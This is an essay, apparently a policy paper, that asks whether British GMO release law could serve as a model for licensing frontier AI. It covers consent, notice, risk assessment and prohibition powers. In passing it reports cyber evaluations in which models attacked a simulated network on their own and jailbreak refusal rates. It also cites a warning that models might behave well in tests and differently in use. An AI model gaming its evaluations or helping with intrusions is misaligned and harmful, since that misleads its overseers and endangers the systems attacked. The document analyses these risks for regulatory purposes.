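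This longer procedure should apply to releasing open weights, not to hosted access. A literal copy of the GMO rules would put ChatGPT through it, because hosted access would count as marketing.

Expiry dates are worth copying, though ten years is far too long. A hosted model's consent might last one year. To renew it, the developer would have to submit current evaluation results, which would also catch the combined effect of small updates. Under the 2002 Regulations, as made, a holder who has applied to renew may continue to market the product under the old conditions until there is a decision, so renewal does not interrupt supply.

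### Lighter rules for some plants

Since April 2022, developers in England have been able to run a field trial of a "qualifying higher plant" by giving 20 days' notice instead of getting consent. A qualifying plant is a GMO whose genetic changes could have occurred naturally or through certain traditional techniques. Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Genetically Modified Organisms (Deliberate Release) (Amendment) (England) Regulations* (2022) gives the purpose as removing the need for a risk assessment and consent. The notice covers little more than the people responsible, the species and the dates. Marketing such a plant still required full consent.

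Ministers did this without a new Act. They exempted the plants from section 111 and used the duty to give notice under section 108, which had been in force since 1991. They also exempted the plants from the section 108 risk assessment, although that duty had apparently never applied to releases.

The *Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023* then created the lighter regime for "precision bred" plants, and regulations made in 2025 set out the procedure. For a field trial, the developer sends a release notice at least 20 days ahead, according to draft guidance by ACRE (2025). Defra then publishes information about the trial on a register, as *Submitting a release notice for a precision bred plant* explains.

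Marketing a plant requires more than a notice. Defra's *Precision Breeding Regulatory Overview* (2025) explains that Defra must first confirm that the plant is precision bred, and that ACRE has 90 days to make a recommendation before Defra does so. ACRE's task is narrower than under the GMO rules because it advises on whether the plant is precision bred, not on whether it is safe. Food and animal feed made from the plant need a separate authorisation.

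The EU has moved in the same direction. Its 2026 law on new genomic techniques, such as gene editing, divides plants into two categories. The first covers plants with limited changes that could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding. Once an authority has verified that a plant belongs in this category, most GMO rules no longer apply to it. Other plants still need a full authorisation. The law excludes plants edited to tolerate herbicides from the first category, however small the change, so it partly uses the product trigger described earlier.

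Supporters of the English changes think the old procedure was out of proportion to the risk. *Statutory Instrument for Affirmative procedure*, a briefing from the MPs and peers in the APPG on Science and Technology in Agriculture, said scientists would be able to test how gene-edited crops perform in the field without the burdens of a GMO trial. Baroness Hayman, a Defra minister, called the new system "science-based and proportionate" when she introduced the 2025 regulations in the House of Lords (Hansard, *Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Regulations 2025*, 2025).

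The government's list shows 33 notices with reference numbers from 2022 to 2025, compared with eight applications for consent to release. Some of the developers who gave notice might have applied for consent under the old rules, so requiring consent would not necessarily have prevented all 33 trials. Several of the eight applications were for vaccines and other medical research, which the notice route does not cover.

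Critics objected to the idea and to how ministers carried it out. OF&G (2022), a body that certifies organic farms, told a House of Lords committee that it was wrong and potentially very harmful to treat gene editing as if it were traditional breeding. The committee found the lack of guidance on the change unsatisfactory, according to Seed World's *Lack of Guidance on Regulatory Change on use of Genetically Modified Plants*. Developers would decide for themselves whether their plants qualified. The change also ended public consultation on these trials, so neighbours lost the chance to raise concerns beforehand.

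Another objection to the precision bred category is that changes which are each possible in nature can be very unlikely to occur there together. *UK Finalizes Precision Breeding Rules for Plants*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the rules set no specific limit on the number or size of the changes in a precision bred plant, provided that they could have arisen through traditional processes.

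I find the supporters more persuasive on field trials, which are small and which a developer can usually end by destroying the plants.

 

The reason England relaxed its rules matters more for AI than the relaxation itself. Supporters argued mainly that these particular plants resembled ones breeders could already produce, rather than that decades of GMO trials had passed without harm. England moved from consent to notice for plants with a familiar equivalent. Plants containing genes from other species still need consent, although universities have tested them under Part VI since the 1990s, so experience of the regime was not enough by itself to remove the requirement.

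The nearest AI equivalent would be a model with no dangerous capabilities beyond those of models anyone can already download. Notice would be enough for such a model, because refusing consent would protect nobody. But it would be hard for a developer to prove that its model qualifies. *Releasing precision bred plants into the environment*, the government's guidance, tells plant developers to confirm by analysis, such as DNA sequencing, that no foreign genes remain, and warns that releasing a plant that fails the criteria could be an unauthorised GMO release. No test can show with the same confidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. An authority should therefore check a claim of equivalence before release, as Defra does before a precision bred plant goes on sale.

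### What AI developers must tell the authorities

Most existing AI laws are closer to requiring notice than permission, and they differ in what the authority can do once it has the information.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that a model will meet it. The notice can be due during training, well before release. The Commission can later demand information, evaluate the model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and it can fine a developer that refuses. But the developer can release the model without waiting for any of this. These later powers may be enough for a hosted model, but the Commission could end up using them too late if the weights are open.

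California's SB 53 relies more on publicity. A large developer must publish its safety framework and, by the time it deploys a new frontier model, a report on that model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, but no official can block a model's release on the grounds that its report is alarming. The US order of June 2026 on government access to models is weaker still, because it is voluntary.

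The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants safety evidence before release. This would go further than requiring notice, but it would amount to requiring consent only if an authority had to accept the evidence. The value of the evidence would depend heavily on whether Parliament also gave an authority the power to halt deployment.

| Scheme | What the developer must do | What the authority can do next |
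|---|---|---|
| GMO release | Apply and wait for consent | Refuse, or consent with conditions |
| English plant trial, 2022 route | Give 20 days' notice | Prohibit the release |
| Marketing a precision bred plant | Submit a notice and wait for confirmation | Decline to confirm the plant's status |
| EU AI Act | Notify within two weeks of meeting the threshold | Investigate, then require restriction or withdrawal |
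| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and a report on each new model | Seek penalties for breaches of the Act |
| US order of June 2026 | Nothing, since access is voluntary | Nothing that binds the developer |
| Commons committee's proposal | Produce safety evidence before release | Depends on the powers Parliament grants |

Section 108, as Parliament wrote it, would provide a middle option between the EU's notification and full consent. A developer would assess its model, give notice and wait for a fixed period. During that time, officials could demand more information and, if the answers worried them, direct the developer to apply for consent. Most models would pass through quickly, and the authority could concentrate on the few that needed a decision. Ministers apparently never brought into force the parts of section 108 that this process would depend on.

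### Fitting a review to the pace of AI releases

Suppose an authority receives an application on 1 October and follows the GMO release procedure. The 90 days start that day, so the decision is due by 29 December, or by 28 January if the minister uses the full 30 extra days for public comments. The minister cannot decide much before the end of November, because the comment period lasts at least 60 days. The marketing procedure could take longer. If a favourable report appeared on the register on 29 December, comments would stay open until 27 January, and the decision would come after that.

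Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in about seven weeks by Artificial Analysis's count. If Google had applied for consent for each model on its release date, it would have submitted all four applications before the minister could lawfully decide the first.

This would not have limited Google to a few models a year, because the applications would have run side by side. If officials had enough staff and did not stop the clock, users would still have received four models in about seven weeks, but two to four months later than they did. But three months is a large part of a frontier model's commercial life, though only a small part of a wheat variety's.

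The simplest way to shorten the wait is to drop the 60-day comment period, which is less useful for AI. An authority could also start its review earlier, with developers giving notice when training begins and sending evaluation results as they obtain them, so that officials have only the finished model left to examine. British law on GMOs already sets time limits of 20, 45 and 90 days for different risks. However, a deadline shorter than the time needed to test a model achieves little, because officials who are not ready will pause it by asking for more information. A statute could limit them to one such request unless the developer's answer was incomplete.

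Approval by default would put more pressure on officials, since a developer could go ahead if the deadline passed without a decision. The contained-use rules already work this way for a site's first class 2 project. But an overloaded authority could end up approving a model that nobody has examined. That may be tolerable for hosted access, because the authority could still order the developer to withdraw the model. It would be reckless for open weights, and their release should still require explicit approval.

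Reviewing related models together would save the most work. Defra accepts one marketing notice for several precision bred plants if they belong to the same species, were produced with the same breeding techniques and have the same changes to their characteristics. For AI, the equivalent conditions might be the same base model, the same training methods and the same results on capability evaluations.

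The condition about results is essential because a shared name is weak evidence of what a model can do. Artificial Analysis scored Gemini 4 Carbon nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, so a review of Argon would have been a poor basis for approving Carbon. A developer could instead submit the most capable member of a family for full review. It could then release smaller or cheaper versions just by giving notice, if they scored no higher on the dangerous-capability tests and had safeguards at least as strong. Developers often release the smaller versions first, and this rule would give them a reason to reverse the order.

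## Assessing each case on its own

Reviewing one model on behalf of a whole family makes sense only if somebody examines that model closely. Under the GMO rules, that examination is the environmental risk assessment, which the applicant writes and ACRE checks.

### The organism, the trait, the place and the use

The European Union's 2001 directive requires a case-by-case assessment. The applicant has to consider together the organism, the modified trait, the environment that will receive the organism, and the intended use. The information the applicant needs varies with all four, and with any GMOs already in that environment.

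A genetically modified plant needs to be assessed together with the place where it will grow. For example, a gene that lets a plant survive the weedkiller glufosinate gives it no advantage in a field that nobody sprays with glufosinate. On a farm that relies on glufosinate to clear its weeds, stray plants with the gene could become a nuisance.

Each assessment applies to a gene in a particular organism, place and use, not to the gene alone. Consent to grow modified wheat on a research farm does not allow anyone to sell it. Selling it would need a separate, fuller assessment. For AI, an assessment would apply to a model together with its safeguards, the tools it can use and the people who have access to it.

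### What counts as harm

Applicants assess the risk of "damage to the environment". Under the *Environmental Protection Act 1990*, the presence of escaped or released GMOs counts as damage if they could harm the health of humans or the environment, even if only in large numbers. The environment includes land, air, water and the organisms they support, so a modified bacterium in a person's gut counts as present in the environment.

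Until 2002, the definition of damage covered only harm to living organisms. The 2002 Regulations removed that limit in England, so harm to soil or water can now count as damage.

These definitions would be too narrow for an AI statute because they leave out money, property and public institutions. A cyberattack that closed a hospital would count as harm, but one that emptied a million bank accounts might not. The definitions would also be too wide, because almost any capable model could damage someone's health, for instance by giving bad medical advice. If the mere presence of such a model amounted to damage, almost every release would count as damaging.

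Section 107 partly solves the second problem by letting ministers make regulations that exclude specified kinds of harm. It would be simpler for an AI statute to start with a short list of severe harms, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and let ministers add to it.

### The six steps

The European Commission's *Commission Directive (EU) 2018/350* (2018) rewrote the method of assessment, drawing on guidance for applications to market modified plants. An applicant now works through six steps for each area of risk:

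1. In problem formulation, the applicant compares the GMO with an unmodified organism, lists the differences, and identifies the harm each difference might do and how it could come about. The applicant may not leave out a harm because it is unlikely.
2. In hazard characterisation, the applicant assumes that the harm happens and estimates how serious it would be.
3. In exposure characterisation, the applicant estimates how likely the harm is in the receiving environment.
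4. In risk characterisation, the applicant combines the seriousness with the likelihood and describes the uncertainty.
5. In risk management, the applicant proposes measures that reduce the hazard, the exposure or both.
6. In the overall conclusion, the applicant evaluates the risk that would remain with those measures in place and proposes how to monitor it.

The assessment for plants covers seven areas of risk, including invasiveness, effects on other species, and human and animal health. Applicants should use numbers where they can. Otherwise they grade each hazard, exposure and risk as high, moderate, low or negligible, and explain what the grades mean.

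The assessment relies heavily on comparing the GMO with the unmodified organism, called the comparator. This separates the effects of the modification from the effects of farming in general. Ordinary crops also shed seed, feed insects and cause allergies, and they can be grown without a minister's consent. For a marketing application, the comparator must suit the receiving environment and have a similar genetic background to the GMO, and the applicant must justify the choice.

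### A field trial of modified camelina

Rothamsted Research, an agricultural institute in Hertfordshire, grows genetically modified camelina, a small-seeded oil crop. The plants in its current trial carry added genes that change the oil in their seeds. Some make the omega-3 fatty acids found in fish oil, and others make the pigment astaxanthin or substitutes for milk fat.

Rothamsted Research's *Application for consent to release a GMO* covers nine possible hazards. It uses an older layout, which splits problem formulation into two steps and has no separate step for risk characterisation, but the reasoning is much the same. The first hazard is that the modified plants might become weeds.

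Ordinary camelina, the comparator, is an annual that competes badly with weeds unless farmers manage it. The modification might make it hardier, intentionally or not. Any resulting harm would be very small, because farmers could easily kill the plants by cultivating the soil or spraying. Harm would also be very unlikely, since seed or pollen would have to leave the site and produce plants that survived elsewhere, and no compatible wild relatives grow nearby. Rothamsted proposed to reduce the chance further by carrying seed in sealed containers, cleaning its machinery, deterring birds and growing no other camelina within 750 metres. It concluded that the overall risk was negligible.

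Most of the other hazards are rated "very low", which is not one of the directive's four grades, and the risk table gives no scale for it. The application's summary rates one hazard, the effect of different farming methods, as "very low", while the table rates it "negligible". The difference hardly matters for camelina, but the grades are clearly judgements, not measurements.

According to ACRE's *Advice on an application for deliberate release of a GMO* (2024), the committee and members of the public both asked whether the added genes might be active in the leaves as well as the seeds. Rothamsted replied with published results from earlier trials. It also reduced the number of genes and cut the trial area from 15,675 square metres to 4,650. ACRE relied on the smaller area when it concluded that the risks were "extremely low".

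The committee also decided that it did not need to know how many copies of each gene the plants contained or whether the genes remained stable over several generations, because the trial was small and nobody would eat the crop. It added that anyone who wanted to grow such plants on a larger scale would need to examine the effects of the new oils on wildlife in detail. Case-by-case assessment therefore made the trial easier to approve without making a commercial release any easier.

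Defra granted Rothamsted consent for the trial on 25 March 2024, with 14 conditions. The minister had also consulted Natural England and agreed the terms with the Food Standards Agency and, on human health, with HSE. At least a week before each sowing, Rothamsted must tell Defra which modified plants it will use. Vandalism counts as an emergency, and Rothamsted must report it within 36 hours. Inspectors from the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA) visited the Hertfordshire site in July 2025. APHA's *Growing season field inspection report* (2025) records that the trial met its conditions and that the inspectors identified no risks.

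New evidence can reopen an assessment. After a 2016 study suggested that omega-3 oils in the diet of cabbage white caterpillars might alter the adults' weight and wings, officials asked ACRE about an earlier camelina trial. The committee thought the data relevant but saw no reason to change its advice.

### The same steps for a frontier model

Suppose OpenAI had to write this kind of assessment for GPT-6 Astra, one of its recent models, and began with the risk that someone would use it to break into an organisation's computers.

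Problem formulation would go fairly well. The things to protect would include hospitals, banks and power supplies. The routes to harm include stolen weights, a model that attacks a system without instructions, and a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets round the model's safeguards. OpenAI already defines the capability that worries it most. A model reaches its "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. After preliminary tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

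Hazard characterisation is harder because the damage depends so much on the victim. Breaking into a bakery's network does less harm than breaking into a water company's. An authority could make assessments comparable by specifying a few scenarios that every developer must use.

Exposure depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how often the safeguards would stop them. In OpenAI's own tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse some requests every time and OpenAI may notice the account, so the calculation only shows that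 a refusal rate is not the same as the likelihood of harm.

The method is hardest to apply at risk characterisation. Rothamsted could combine a very small harm with a very small chance and get "negligible" without precise figures for either. For Astra, the possible harm is severe, so the answer depends almost entirely on its likelihood, which is largely unknown.

OpenAI has more to offer on risk management, where it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk and monitors their use across conversations. These measures reduce exposure while the model stays on OpenAI's servers, but an authority could not rely on them if the weights were published. The overall conclusion would then have to state whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but Part VI sets no threshold that an AI regulator could borrow.

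### Choosing a comparator

A frontier model has no unmodified version to compare it with. An untrained network can do nothing, so comparing against one would attribute every ability to the new model, including abilities that people already have from other sources. Three other comparators are possible.

| Comparator | What an authority could learn from it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's previous model | What the new model can do that the old one could not | The old model may itself be dangerous, and its developer may still be able to withdraw it |
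| The best model anyone can download | Whether refusing consent would keep a capability from attackers | It improves with every open-weight release |
| The same task without AI | How much AI helps in total | It ignores the AI that people already have |

The best downloadable model is the most useful baseline for deciding a single application, but using it as the only baseline would allow risk to build up. Suppose each new open-weight model scored 10% higher on some dangerous task than the best one before it. Each application would show only a small increase, but after ten releases the score would be about 2.6 times as high.

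GMO law limits this problem in two ways. Modified camelina is still compared with ordinary camelina, however many modified varieties come onto the market, and anyone applying to market a GMO must consider its long-term effects together with those of GMOs released earlier. An AI authority should likewise require two comparisons, one with the best downloadable model and one with a fixed baseline, such as the same task without AI.

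An AI review would also need an equivalent of the receiving environment. For a hacking capability, this would be the computer systems the model could reach and the people who defend them. For a biological capability, it would include access to laboratories and materials. These environments vary and can change quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded to AISI's latest results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. If they fixed their weaknesses, the same model would become less dangerous.

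An authority could give defenders access to a model before anyone else. Similarly, Rothamsted restricts its modified plants and also makes their surroundings safer by clearing other camelina from the land around its plots.

### A test on a simulated network

AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to find out whether a model could plan and carry out an attack without human help. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), security specialists had reviewed the network's design and the testers had planted no route into it, so the models had to find their own.

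AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

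This is strong evidence of a new capability. Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least about 78% on that network, with 95% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol was also used as a comparator, and its results were very different.

The size of the difference depends on the test, though. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the model with the same earlier one on narrower tasks. The new and earlier models scored 100% and 94% at simulated network attacks, 100% and 85% at finding and exploiting flaws, and 52% and 51% at evasion. An authority that saw only those scores might have called the new model a modest improvement, while one that saw only AISI's result might have missed that evasion had barely changed.

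Evasion matters because Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders. AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and a setup error gave the models a head start. An authority could conclude from the result that someone who stole the weights, or downloaded them if OpenAI published them, would have a very capable attacker. It could conclude little about what an ordinary customer can do with the hosted model, and it could not assume that the models would defeat an alert defender. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

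The test is also limited as a basis for future decisions, because once every new model passes, it can no longer distinguish between them and the authority needs a harder one. Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". By contrast, Rothamsted's inspectors can look for stray camelina in the same way every year.

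### A trial with novices in a laboratory

AISI tested what a model can do by itself. For biological weapons, an authority also needs to know how much a model helps a person with practical work, which a question-and-answer test measures poorly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing human cells and producing a harmless virus. Nobody gave them instructions or told them which materials to use. The researchers assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic,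 Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, which was not a significant difference. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Its members also tended to get further through the procedures. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

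The headline result is only partly reassuring, because just nine people completed the sequence and the confidence interval for the main comparison runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The 2001 directive requires marketing applicants to state, where possible, what size of effect each study is designed to detect. An AI authority should ask for the same, since a trial may find no significant difference only because it was too small.

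The trial also measured only how much AI helped novices in 2025 compared with using the internet alone. It cannot show what a trained biologist could do with a model, or how a model from late 2026 compares with one people can already download. Nearly eight months passed between the start of the trial and publication, well over the 90 days allowed for a GMO decision, and developers had released better models by then. An authority would probably have to commission such trials continuously and use them to check whether faster tests have any predictive value, instead of waiting for a new trial with each application.

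### Objections from drug regulation

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the most careful account of why this kind of evidence may not support a licensing decision. It examines "approval regulation", in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The paper's model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but most of the argument also applies to GMO consents.

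A drug is a particular molecule, so regulators can combine data from thousands of patients who took the same thing. An AI model changes when someone fine-tunes it or connects it to new software, so evidence about one version may not hold for another. The company that offers the model to the public may also be different from the one that trained it.

GMO law already allows for some of this variety. Rothamsted's consent covers a range of gene combinations, and Rothamsted must name the plants before each sowing so that inspectors can catch anything outside that range. In an earlier Rothamsted application, some plants might not have counted as GMOs, but ACRE considered whether they added to the risk whatever their legal status. An AI consent could similarly list the permitted modifications, tools and safeguards, and the material-change test would apply to anything else, at least for hosted models.

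Uncertainty is a more serious obstacle. Drug regulators know most of the things that can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they happen. Carpenter and Ezell argue that AI regulators may be unable to list all the possible harms, let alone assign probabilities to them. Experts who try to attack a model test mainly for dangers they have already imagined. Bank regulators did the same before 2008, and their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

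The GMO regime offers a partial answer to this objection because it has never depended on large samples. Officials approved the camelina trial using biological reasoning, earlier trials and a few grades expressed in words. That was defensible because the trial was too small for a mistake to do much damage. Releasing an AI to a few hundred customers first offers some of the same protection, but publishing its weights offers none. The objection is therefore much stronger against consent for open weights, and the sensible response there is to demand better evidence rather than give up on approval.

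Carpenter and Ezell's third concern is that risks from AI can spread. An abandoned drug is harmless, but someone could steal an unreleased model and use it, so approval might have to begin before release. Risks can also cross borders, which makes agreement between countries more important than it is for drugs. This is a stronger objection to using medicines law as a template than to using Part VI, which Parliament wrote for things that spread. Even so, Rothamsted could limit spread through distance, bird deterrents and camelina's inability to compete with weeds, none of which has a close equivalent for a computer file.

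Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI. They point out that American drug regulation began in 1906 without any power to block a new drug, added review before sale in the 1930s, and required proof of effectiveness only from 1962. AI regulators could likewise start with lighter rules and learn from them. They admit that this would work badly if society could not easily recover from the first severe harm. AI is also changing too fast for regulators to spend half a century learning, and Parliament regulated GMOs without waiting for an accident.

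### Models without an intended use

A GMO's intended use considerably narrows what assessors must examine. Nobody would eat Rothamsted's camelina, so ACRE did not need a food safety assessment. The uses of a general-purpose AI model are not limited in this way, and no assessor could examine them all.

The objection holds for a model's benefits and everyday effects. An authority could not predict how a model would change teaching, office work or friendships, and it should not claim to. But GMO assessment has always covered more than intended use. Applicants must consider unintended changes, accidental spread and the transfer of genes to other species, and Rothamsted also had to plan for vandalism. Knowing the intended use mainly helps an assessor estimate exposure.

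For AI, the conditions of release could define each case. A developer would state who will have access, through what tools, with what safeguards and on what scale, and then assess a standard list of severe harms under those conditions. The same model might be acceptable for hospitals that have signed a contract and unacceptable as a free download. The authority could not declare a model safe in general. Its consent would mean that the developer had addressed the listed harms, and the authority would need to keep adding to the list.

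### Who writes the assessment

Rothamsted identified the hazards in its own trial, graded them and proposed the precautions. OpenAI does much the same for its models. Its claim that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than its predecessor is based on testing that it organised, some of which outsiders carried out. This arrangement has an obvious conflict of interest, but also a practical justification, because the applicant knows the product best and should bear the cost of showing that it is safe.

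ACRE can check an applicant's work largely by reading it, because its members know how camelina grows and independent scientists have published on the same genes. Frontier models would be harder to review this way. Carpenter and Ezell warn that training could lead advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use, a problem that does not arise with plants. Much of the relevant evidence about frontier models is also confidential, and developers' records of their own testing are inconsistent.

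An independent reviewer of AI would have to run tests as well as read reports. It would need access to the model with and without its safeguards, permission to fine-tune it, and the developer's full test results, including unfavourable ones. The directive has useful rules requiring marketing applicants to supply their raw data in a form that others can analyse and to meet recognised laboratory standards in their studies. AI has few settled standards of that kind, so the authority might have to write its own.

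A British authority would also need staff, because a rule that developers must keep testing after release would achieve little unless someone checked. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. They also note that American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, though a British authority would oversee far fewer companies than American bank regulators do.

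Two bodies could divide the work. AISI, or a successor with legal powers, would repeat the most important tests, and a separate committee like ACRE would judge whether the whole assessment supported the release, so that the testers would not be the only judges of their own tests. The committee would need members who understand cyber defence, biology and how criminals work, as well as machine learning, because much of the risk depends on the conditions into which the model is released.

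## The minister's power to prohibit

If both bodies thought a model too dangerous to release, the minister could block its release by refusing consent. Refusal would not stop a developer that already had consent or never needed it. For GMOs, section 110 of the *Environmental Protection Act 1990* allows the minister to serve a prohibition notice in both cases.

### How a prohibition notice works

The minister can serve a notice on anyone they have "reason to believe" is keeping GMOs, or is planning to import, acquire, release or market them. The minister must also think that the activity would involve "a risk of causing damage to the environment", but the recipient need not have broken any rule.

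The threshold for prohibition is low, because the risk does not have to be serious, likely or imminent. Released GMOs count as damage as soon as they are present and capable of harm, so the minister does not have to expect any actual harm. Suppose a lorry carrying modified oilseed rape might spill seed on a verge, where the plants could crowd out wild flowers if enough of them grew. The possible spill would be a risk of damage, even if nobody could tell whether the flowers would decline.

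The notice must state that the minister holds this opinion, what it forbids, and when it takes effect, if not immediately. The Act does not require the notice to explain the opinion, although it does require the minister to give reasons when asking an applicant for more information. Section 110 also does not require the minister to consult ACRE, hear from the recipient beforehand or pay compensation. A notice has no expiry date, but the minister can withdraw it at any time.

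A notice can forbid an activity altogether or only in specified circumstances. For example, a minister could stop a company planting modified beet near the coast, where wild sea beet grows, but allow its inland trials to continue. Partial prohibitions would be especially useful for AI, because an authority could let people keep talking to a model while forbidding it to run code on other people's systems. They also do less harm than full prohibitions if the authority turns out to be wrong.

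The power to forbid keeping an organism is the strongest. Anyone who receives such a notice must dispose of the organism as quickly and safely as practicable, or as the notice specifies. The AI equivalent would be an order to delete a model's weights, and withdrawing the notice later would not bring them back. Developers spend so much on training that deletion should be a last resort. An AI statute could let the authority order a developer to store the weights offline, unused, while the two sides argue about the evidence.

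It is less clear that a minister could use section 110 to have plants in an open field destroyed. The Act treats keeping and releasing as separate activities and expects people who keep organisms to control them, but nobody controls a released crop. The recipient of a notice could therefore argue that they no longer "keep" the plants. An AI statute should state what a notice can require both before and after a release.

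According to the official annotations in *Environmental Protection Act 1990, Section 110* (1990), the section has been only partly in force, "for certain purposes", since February 1993, so a minister would have to check that the power is available for the activity in question. Parliament should avoid repeating this with AI, because a minister should not have to find out during an emergency which parts of a power are in force.

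Prohibition notices go on a public register, which anyone can inspect for free, unless the minister thinks an entry would harm national security. An AI register should include them too, because seeing which companies and activities had been restricted would help outsiders judge whether ministers were using the power fairly.

### Refusing, revoking and banning

Section 111 already forbids the release, so refusing consent adds no new prohibition. Varying or revoking a consent affects the person who holds it. A prohibition notice can apply to people who have been neither refused nor granted consent, such as a plant developer in England who has given 20 days' notice of a field trial and does not need consent.

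The Act expressly allows the minister to serve a notice on a consent holder, and this power therefore overlaps with the power to revoke. Section 110 lacks the limits on revocation described earlier, so a minister who regretted a consent but had learned nothing new could be tempted to serve a notice instead. A court would probably ask why the minister had reached a different decision on the same evidence.

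If an AI statute lets ministers act on a new reading of old evidence, it should state that power in its rules on revocation and require ministers to explain why they changed their minds. It should not leave them to infer the power from an equivalent of section 110.

Banning a whole class of organisms would need new legislation, because a section 110 notice binds only the person who receives it. Ministers can require consent for a class, but a policy of rejecting all applications without considering them would be unlawful.

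The same distinction is useful in arguments about AI, where people often treat any power to stop a model as a step towards stopping the field. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that halting or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. His objection concerns development in general, so it has little force against a notice that restricts one model for a month. He also supports "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. Such a limit would apply to every developer, so a minister could not impose it through notices served on one company at a time.

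### Conditions, inspectors and penalties

A ban is useful only if someone can find out that it is needed and then enforce it. Sections 112 to 121 provide most of the means of doing both.

Under section 112, the minister can make a consent subject to any condition that serves to prevent environmental damage. The Act also adds some conditions automatically. Consent holders must keep up with new techniques for preventing damage and tell the minister at once if a better one becomes available than their consent requires. This duty would suit AI well, because a developer that found a more reliable way to block requests for help with cyberattacks would have to report it, and the authority could then make it compulsory.

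Section 113 lets ministers set fees that cover, as far as practicable, the cost of handling consents. An AI authority that had to run its own tests would cost much more than one that mostly read applications, and it could charge developers so that it would not have to compete with hospitals for public money.

Inspectors can enter premises, other than homes, where they believe someone is keeping GMOs or has released them. They must normally enter at a reasonable time, but can do so at any hour if they think there is an immediate risk of damage. They can carry out tests, take samples, copy records, seize organisms as evidence and require people to answer questions. Prosecutors cannot use those answers against the person who gave them, which should make employees more willing to talk.

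An AI inspector would need similar powers. Sampling a model would mean running it, and the relevant records would include training logs and the developer's unpublished test results. The premises might belong to a cloud company that does not know what its customer is doing with the servers. A right to enter the building would achieve little without a right to use the computers, so the statute should explicitly let inspectors use them.

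Section 116 lets the minister require information from anyone who is involved, or about to be involved, with GMOs. This could partly make up for the missing power under section 108 to question someone who has given notice, but section 116 too is only partly in force.

Under section 117, an inspector who finds a GMO that is causing "imminent danger of damage to the environment" can seize it and make it harmless, by destroying it if necessary, without waiting for the minister. The inspector must then report in writing as soon as possible. Imminent danger is thus the test in GMO law for an official acting alone on the spot, while a minister with time to consider the evidence can act on much less.

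Section 118 makes it a crime to ignore a prohibition notice, punishable by up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Releasing a GMO without a required consent carries up to five years. It is strange that defying a minister's direct order is the lesser offence. An AI statute should probably punish it more severely than unauthorised release, since a developer that has received a notice cannot claim to have misunderstood the rules. Lying to obtain a consent also carries up to two years. For most of the main offences, including breach of a notice, defendants have a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

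Consent holders have a general duty to take the measures necessary to prevent damage from a release. If the authorities prosecute one for failing in that duty, section 119 puts the burden of proof on the defendant, who must show that no further measures were necessary. Where a consent requires the holder to record compliance with a condition, a missing entry counts as evidence of a breach. There is a good case for placing the burden of proof on AI developers too, because they know far more about their models' safeguards than a prosecutor does. The case is weaker where the penalty is prison, because a developer might be unable to prove that a safeguard nobody had thought of was unnecessary.

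After a conviction, the court can order the offender to repair the harm. Ministers can also arrange the repair themselves and recover the cost, although they need permission from any other landowner whose land the work would affect. Both powers work only if the harm can be repaired. A court could order a developer to pay for rebuilding a hospital's computer system, but it could not recover patient records a thief had already sold.

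### Challenging a decision in court

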